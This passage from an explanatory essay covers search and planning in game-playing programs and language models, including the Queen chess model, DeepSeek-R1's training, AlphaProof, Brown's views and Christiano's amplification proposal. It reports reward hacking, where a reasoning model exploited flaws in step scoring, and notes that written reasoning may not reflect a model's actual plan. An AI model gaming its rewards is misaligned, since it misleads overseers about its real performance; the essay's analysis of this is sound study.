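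Irrelevant text can still affect how a model ranks moves. When Parfenova gave a model a brief explanation from a different puzzle, the model ranked the correct move in its top three 26% of the time, down from 42% with no explanation. All three studies used small or older models, so their percentages may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

### Searching around a model or in its text

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues gave a language model two kinds of search in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024). The model has 2.7 billion parameters and the same design as Google's Gemini, but it was trained only on games written as text and cannot hold a conversation. Given a board, it lists the legal moves and estimates the chance of winning after each. It learned to make these estimates from Stockfish's evaluations. It can also write out the board that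 results from a move.

In external search, a separate program runs MCTS and calls the model to evaluate moves and produce the next board. This lets the program search without a copy of the rules, as MuZero does. The model was reliable enough for this, since it produced the correct next board 99.6% of the time even for randomly generated positions.

| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over no search |
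|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | – |
| 100 | 2,988 | 65 |
| 250 | 3,088 | 165 |
| 500 | 3,131 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 234 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 286 |

Starting from 100 simulations, each doubling added about 50 rating points on average. The rating scale is based on Stockfish's blitz ratings at different strengths, although the model with search would be too slow to play blitz.

In internal search, the model writes the whole search as text in a single reply. Schultz and colleagues trained the model on minimax trees written as text and built with Stockfish's evaluations. The prompt sets how many moves to explore and how deep to search. The model evaluates the moves, writes out the boards after the best ones, evaluates the replies and carries the results back to the starting position. In one position, it first rated a move to d6 highest. After looking one step further along its top three moves,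 it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

Schultz and colleagues report that the model's rating rose steadily as it wrote out larger searches, up to four moves wide and two levels deep. This gain is not directly comparable with the gain from external search, because they stopped the internal-search games once one side was 12 pawns ahead.

Training a model on written searches does not always improve its play. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained their model on alpha-beta searches described in ordinary language, and it played worse than a version trained on another model's successful answers. Much of the search text was stock phrases that were easy to memorise. Schultz and colleagues' model could already judge positions accurately before it learned to write searches, which probably made its searches more useful.

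### Queen

Bhaskar and colleagues released Queen in October 2026. It combines a chess network with SmolLM3-3B, a general-purpose language model. The chess network, a Leela network with 240 million parameters, reads the board, and added connections pass its activations to the language model. Queen first learned to answer questions about boards, such as which pieces attack a square. It then learned to write explanations from about 8,600 examples by GPT-5.6 Sol, and this training brought its rating to 1,782.

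Seven rounds of further training followed. Each round had five steps:

1. Queen analyses a position and suggests three moves. If Stockfish rates all three as mistakes, its own best move replaces the worst one.
2. Queen analyses the position after each move. If one of these analyses recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position.
3. Another language model combines the three analyses into an explanation of the original position.
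4. Stockfish compares the new explanation's line with Queen's original line at the first move where they differ. The program keeps the explanation only if the new move is better.
5. Queen trains on the remaining explanations, usually about 250,000 of them.

Like AlphaZero's training, this loop uses lookahead to produce better examples than the network could on its own. Queen's ratings after the seven rounds were 2,024, 2,187, 2,346, 2,539, 2,434, 2,559 and 2,697. The fall in the fifth round is small enough to be chance. During games, Queen writes one explanation and plays the move recommended in it, without running a search.

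### Where Queen's strength comes from

Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) argues that Queen mainly puts a chess engine's judgment into words. The Leela network alone rates 2,987, which is 290 points above Queen. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested versions without some of Queen's parts, before the seven rounds of training:

| Version | Result in games | Puzzles with a sound first move |
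|---|---|---|
| Complete | Rated 1,782 | 73.9% |
| Written list of pieces instead of the Leela network | Lost every game | 9.7% |
| No training on questions about boards | Lost every game | 1.3% |

The chess network was therefore necessary at this stage but not sufficient. The last version still had access to Leela's activations but lost every game because it had not learned to use them.

Novaknown wrongly says that removing the chess network, Leela, lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points. That figure is the difference between the finished Queen's rating of 2,697 and the 514 given to the version without Leela, a rating that only means it lost all its games. Bhaskar and colleagues did not put that version through the seven rounds that the finished Queen went through, so nobody knows how much it would have improved.

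One test of whether Queen copies Leela's moves used 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal choices. Queen chose Leela's preferred move in 46% of them and a move outside Leela's top five in 15%. This rules out exact copying, but Queen could still rely on Leela's activations for most of its judgment and choose differently when the moves are close.

The 915-point rise shows that a language model can learn to choose better moves from combined analyses of later positions. The improvement came from both the model's own analyses and Stockfish, which supplied some moves, corrected the evaluations and filtered the results. The experiment doesn't show whether writing an explanation helps Queen choose a move. Testing that would require a version trained on the same positions to give only the move.

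Queen's puzzle results suggest that it chooses moves better than it explains what follows. Its first move was sound in 91.6% of 1,000 puzzles, compared with 82.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But its whole predicted line was sound in only 68.8%, close to Gemini's 66.9%. When the first move was sound, the rest of the line was also sound about 75% of the time for Queen and 81% for Gemini. Some of this gap may exist because Queen found sound first moves in harder puzzles. We would also expect a gap if Queen often gets a good move from Leela, whose layers can represent later moves, but has trouble putting the continuation into words.

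## What carries over to general-purpose systems

Noam Brown worked on AI for poker and Diplomacy before joining OpenAI, where he worked on o1, its first reasoning model. He argues that language models benefit from extra computation on each problem for much the same reason that game-playing programs benefit from search.

Brown told Latent Space that in poker, Hanabi and Diplomacy, thinking before acting helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. Language models at the time answered immediately. They resembled AlphaGo after its first stage, when it had learned to predict human moves and was strong but not superhuman. AlphaGo's next big gain came from search. Brown concluded that language models needed a general way to think for longer, because making them larger would become too expensive before they reached superintelligence.

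Richard Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods using large amounts of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, building in knowledge helps at first, but progress later levels off. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He names search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily".

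### How far the lessons from games reach

The benefit of search varies too much between games to predict how large it will be in a new kind of task. Search added about 2,100 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's raw network but only 123 to Ataraxos in Stratego, and longer searches barely helped MuZero in Atari games.

More search also brings limited gains if the evaluations stay the same. Extra plies gave Fritz 6 smaller and smaller gains, and KataGo was still vulnerable to the ring attack at ten million visits a move. Sutton's claim holds better for search combined with learning than for search alone, because learning improves the evaluations that search relies on. Deep Blue is also a mixed example of search beating human knowledge, since its designers wrote most of its evaluation by hand.

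Human text gives a language model a good idea of what is worth trying, much as human games did for AlphaStar. Sutton's lesson might seem to favour learning without human examples, as AlphaZero did. Brown says in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore* that this approach dominated reinforcement learning from about 2017 to 2021 but worked poorly in StarCraft. Brown thinks that a large enough network with enough training could in principle manage without human data, but that this is impractical.

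AlphaGo's successors made their last big gain through self-play, which is harder to transfer. Brown told Latent Space that self-play's guarantee of not losing on average is useful only in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and that the same kind of training would produce strange behaviour in mathematics. Developers have instead trained reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check.

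### What most tasks lack

To search, a program must be able to predict what an action leads to and judge whether the result is good. The rules of chess and Go provide both, except that a program has to estimate the value of unfinished games. Other tasks provide less:

| Task | What shows where an action leads | What shows whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Chess or Go | The rules | The rules |
| Formal proof | A proof checker | The proof checker |
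| Programming | Running the code | Tests, which can miss errors |
| Competition mathematics | The solver's own reasoning | The known answer, during training |
| Research report | The writer's own reasoning | Readers' opinions |
| New drug | Experiments | Clinical trials |

Trying an action in the real world is a poor substitute for simulating it, because some actions can't be undone. Brown gives the example of a robot that breaks something. If the robot simulates the movement first and sees the object break, it can choose a different movement. He makes the same distinction in chess, where a model may use a tool to check whether a move is legal, but that differs from playing an illegal move and taking it back.

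Real-world feedback can also be slow. More computation cannot quickly show whether a drug extends human life. Even when answers are easy to check, long reasoning slows research on the models themselves, because a model that thinks for three weeks takes at least three weeks to test.

### Reasoning, sampling and tree search

Brown's argument also requires a method that works across many tasks. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he points out that MCTS suited Go but not poker, while o1's written reasoning works in many domains. Language models can use extra computation in three main ways, not all of which involve lookahead.

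In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each new token can depend on everything before it. The model is looking ahead if it tries an approach in writing, judges where it leads and then decides whether to continue, but not if it is just writing out a long multiplication. Lightman recalls that during o1's development a model began to write that it had made a mistake and needed to step back. He had not expected this from a system that predicts one token at a time.

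A program can also sample many answers independently and return the most common one. This majority vote involves no lookahead, because the program doesn't evaluate the answers. It removes scattered errors but not an error that most of the samples share. Low-temperature play has the same effect in the chess networks trained on weak players' games.

Sampling works better when a program can check the answers. If a model finds the right answer 1% of the time, a hundred samples will include at least one right answer about 63% of the time. A reliable checker will find it, whereas a vote will probably choose a more common wrong answer. Brown calls the difference in difficulty between finding a solution and recognising one the generator-verifier gap. The gap is large for a Sudoku puzzle, but there is none for naming the capital of Bhutan, where extra thinking doesn't help someone who doesn't know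 the answer. Checking complete answers is a shallow form of search, since the program gets no feedback until each answer is finished.

Tree search uses lookahead in the same sense as in chess. It divides an answer into steps, estimates how promising each partial answer is, and explores the best ones further.

Voting has clear limits. In a 2026 lecture, Brown reported that it raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a set of mathematics problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but that the gains stopped before 100 samples. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek compared voting with long reasoning on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, scored 9.3% with one answer per problem and 13.4% when it voted among 64 answers. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, scored 79.8% with one answer per problem.

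DeepSeek's researchers explain that a model can correct its mistakes within a long answer but cannot build on earlier attempts when it samples answers independently. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because R1 had extensive training on this kind of problem and the two models differ in other ways.

R1 still benefited from sampling. Voting among its sampled answers raised its score to 86.7%, or 26 of the test's 30 problems. For 27 problems (90.0%), at least one of 64 attempts was right, so using a perfect checker to select the answers would have added one more correct answer than voting did.

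### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero, with no human examples of reasoning beyond those in its original training text. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program scored them mainly by whether the final answer was right. The training then used each answer's advantage:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

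Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

This is closer to the REINFORCE method described earlier than to AlphaZero, because no search identifies the good steps or supplies better ones. Even so, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although nobody had trained it to do so.

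The model must already be able to solve some problems, because it learns nothing from a question if all 16 of its answers are wrong. DeepSeek's early experiments with smaller models brought no meaningful improvement, and Brown says that GPT-2 would also have gained almost nothing from reasoning. But size isn't the only factor, since DeepSeek later succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics.

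DeepSeek had also tried a method closer to AlphaZero's. It prompted the model to divide its answers into marked steps, used MCTS with a value model to search for solutions, and trained both models on the results. The researchers planned to repeat this loop, but they abandoned it for two reasons:

- **There were too many possible continuations.** If a model chooses from 100,000 tokens, two tokens allow 10 billion combinations, about 14 times as many as six plies of chess with 30 legal moves per position. The team limited how many continuations the search could try from each point, but then it sometimes got stuck on a mediocre approach.
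- **The value model was too hard to train.** It guided every step of the search, so its errors directly affected the answers.

The second problem is probably more fundamental. Go also has far too many continuations to check, but AlphaGo Zero needed only 1,600 simulations because its policy and value network guided the search well. A half-written solution is harder to judge than a Go position. DeepSeek also tried training a model to score individual steps, but found it difficult to define a step or determine whether one was correct. The reasoning model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring, which is known as reward hacking.

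*DeepSeek-R1* says that these failures do not rule out either approach, and that MCTS can help during use if a good value model already exists. In chess, MCTS added 286 rating points to Schultz and colleagues' language model, which could already predict the next board and evaluate positions accurately. Others still pursue tree search in training. *DeepSearch* (2025), for example, applies MCTS to reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

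### From AlphaProof to 10,000 agents

Formal mathematics has much of what DeepSeek's search lacked. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which applied AlphaZero's approach to Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A network proposes a step, Lean works out what remains to be proved, and a tree search selects which attempts to continue. The network then learns from successful proofs.

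AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days. Lean guarantees that a finished proof is correct, but AlphaProof still has to estimate which unfinished proofs are promising.

Later systems have achieved more with long written reasoning. According to Brown's lecture, o1 reasoned for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's gold-medal Olympiad model for hours. A single line of reasoning eventually takes too long, because its tokens are generated one after another. Independent samples can run at the same time, but Brown notes that they use computation less efficiently. Teams of agents, models that work on tasks with some independence, can run in parallel and also share their findings.

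In September 2026 OpenAI used such a team to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning a point where the solution breaks down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

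According to OpenAI's figures, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the agents reached their solution after about 88 hours, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they ran for a combined total of about 100 years and wrote an average of 13 million tokens each. Willison estimates that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million.

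These figures measure how much the agents did, but not how they chose which ideas to pursue, so they don't show whether the agents used a tree search or a value function. The messages suggest that the agents built on one another's work instead of producing independent samples. After the agents found their solution, translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, so the project seems to have differed from AlphaProof, which uses Lean at every step.

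OpenAI's researchers also had a reason to think the problem could be solved, because they started after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working on related problems for almost a year with AI tools, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from those sessions. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, and that the proofs differ significantly.

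### Tasks that nobody can check exactly

It is less clear how much these methods help when a task has no definite right answer. Brown's main example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. No program can determine the best report, but Brown told Latent Space that the product does extremely well and that users can tell a good report from a mediocre one. He calls this an "existence proof" that reasoning models can succeed without easily checked rewards.

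Brown says people, including established AI researchers, often ask him whether reasoning models will ever succeed outside fields like mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Deep Research is partial evidence that they can, but it could be useful even if models are improving much faster in mathematics than in fields where answers are harder to check.

Brown's example shows that progress is possible without exact checking, but the product's popularity does not show how much of its quality comes from longer reasoning. Measuring this would require readers to judge reports the same model wrote using different amounts of reasoning, without knowing which was which.

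DeepSeek's experience helps explain why progress might be slower on open-ended tasks. A language model could reliably judge short answers against a known solution, but this did not work well for long or open-ended writing. For general questions, DeepSeek trained another model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used its scores as rewards. Such scores can support some improvement, but they become a less reliable measure of people's preferences as a model trains to raise them. Because more training on the scores risked reward hacking, DeepSeek used them for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in that stage.

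Brown's test for open-ended work is whether an AI can write a thought-provoking novel. In 2017 he was more than 90% confident that none would do so within ten years. In The Transcript Desk's interview, he says existing models probably could with enough supporting software, but he would want to see them do it with much less.

### Predicting what a system will do

An imitator's training examples are a useful guide to its behaviour. Maia, for instance, tends to make the mistakes that players at its level make. Some chess networks outplayed the weak players they learned from, so *DeepSeek-R1* goes too far when it argues that copying human reasoning caps a model's performance at that of its examples. But those networks gave no sign of finding ideas that all of those players had missed.

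A planner can choose an action that nobody has demonstrated if it predicts a good enough result. The adversary that beat KataGo found a strategy that defeats a superhuman program but loses to amateurs. A planner's goal can therefore be a better guide to the outcome than its past actions. For example, a beginner who cannot guess Stockfish's next move can still safely predict that Stockfish will win.

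Reasoning models learn from human text and then from rewards. R1-Zero's reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese because its rewards didn't require it to use one language. DeepSeek penalised R1-Zero for departing from a reference policy, but replaced that reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow the model's drift away from human writing but not prevent it. Diplodocus, by contrast, kept the same human policy as its reference throughout training.

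Human difficulty can also be a poor guide to what these models can do. When OpenAI entered o1 in an international programming competition, the model earned half the points on a problem that people did badly on, but made almost no progress on one that people found easy. On another problem, Lightman told Sequoia Capital, it kept using an odd method and eventually succeeded. The model had apparently not learned the usual method and kept trying until it found something else, so he did not consider the solution a stroke of genius.

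Planning can make a system easier to predict if people can see the plan. Cicero chose its orders and then wrote messages to fit them. Brown says many AI safety researchers liked how controllable this made it. A model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence of a plan, because the chess experiments showed that the model's answer does not always follow from its reasoning.

Extra computation also makes it harder to establish what a model can do. Brown says in his lecture that safety tests typically spend less than $100 on computation, while a government could spend $10 million running the same model. A test with a small budget may miss abilities that appear only with a larger one. Brown recommends measuring performance at several budgets and projecting the trend, but acknowledges that the only sure way to learn how a model behaves over a month is to run it for a month.

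### Amplification and distillation

AlphaGo Zero has also inspired a proposal for making powerful AI systems safe. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an October 2017 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, divides AlphaGo Zero's training loop into amplification, in which a search improves on the network's choice of move, and distillation, in which the network learns to copy the search.

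Christiano suggests using the same loop with a general-purpose system:

1. Start with a weak model that tries to do what people want.
2. Amplify it by using it many times on one problem. For example, it could divide a question into parts, answer each part and combine the answers.
3. Train the model to give the amplified answer directly.
4. Repeat the process with the improved model.

This approach is attractive because it would not need a reward function that captures everything people care about, which nobody knows how to write. It would still need a way to make the model more capable without changing what it is trying to do. Christiano does not think MCTS would work for this, because using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world could lead to actions that people don't want. But he thinks letting a well-intentioned model think for longer might make it both more capable and better aligned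 with people's wishes.

One commenter on the post pointed out that a game of Go always ends with a winner, so the network's predictions can be checked against the actual result. When a model combines its own answers to a question, there is no such result to check the combination against, so a mistake could carry over into later rounds.

Another commenter argued that the distillation step is the hardest to make safe. Distillation can transfer ability. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on answers from R1, and it scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 47.0% for a same-sized model trained by reinforcement learning without those answers. But this tests only the distillation half of Christiano's loop, since R1 was a separate and much larger model, and the scores don't measure the model's intentions.

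Game-playing networks give some reason to worry about what distillation leaves out. Braun's chess network played far worse alone than with even a short search, and Leela's final policy missed winning moves that its training search would have found. If a general-purpose model lost some of the amplified system's caution in the same way, a test of its average performance might not reveal the loss.
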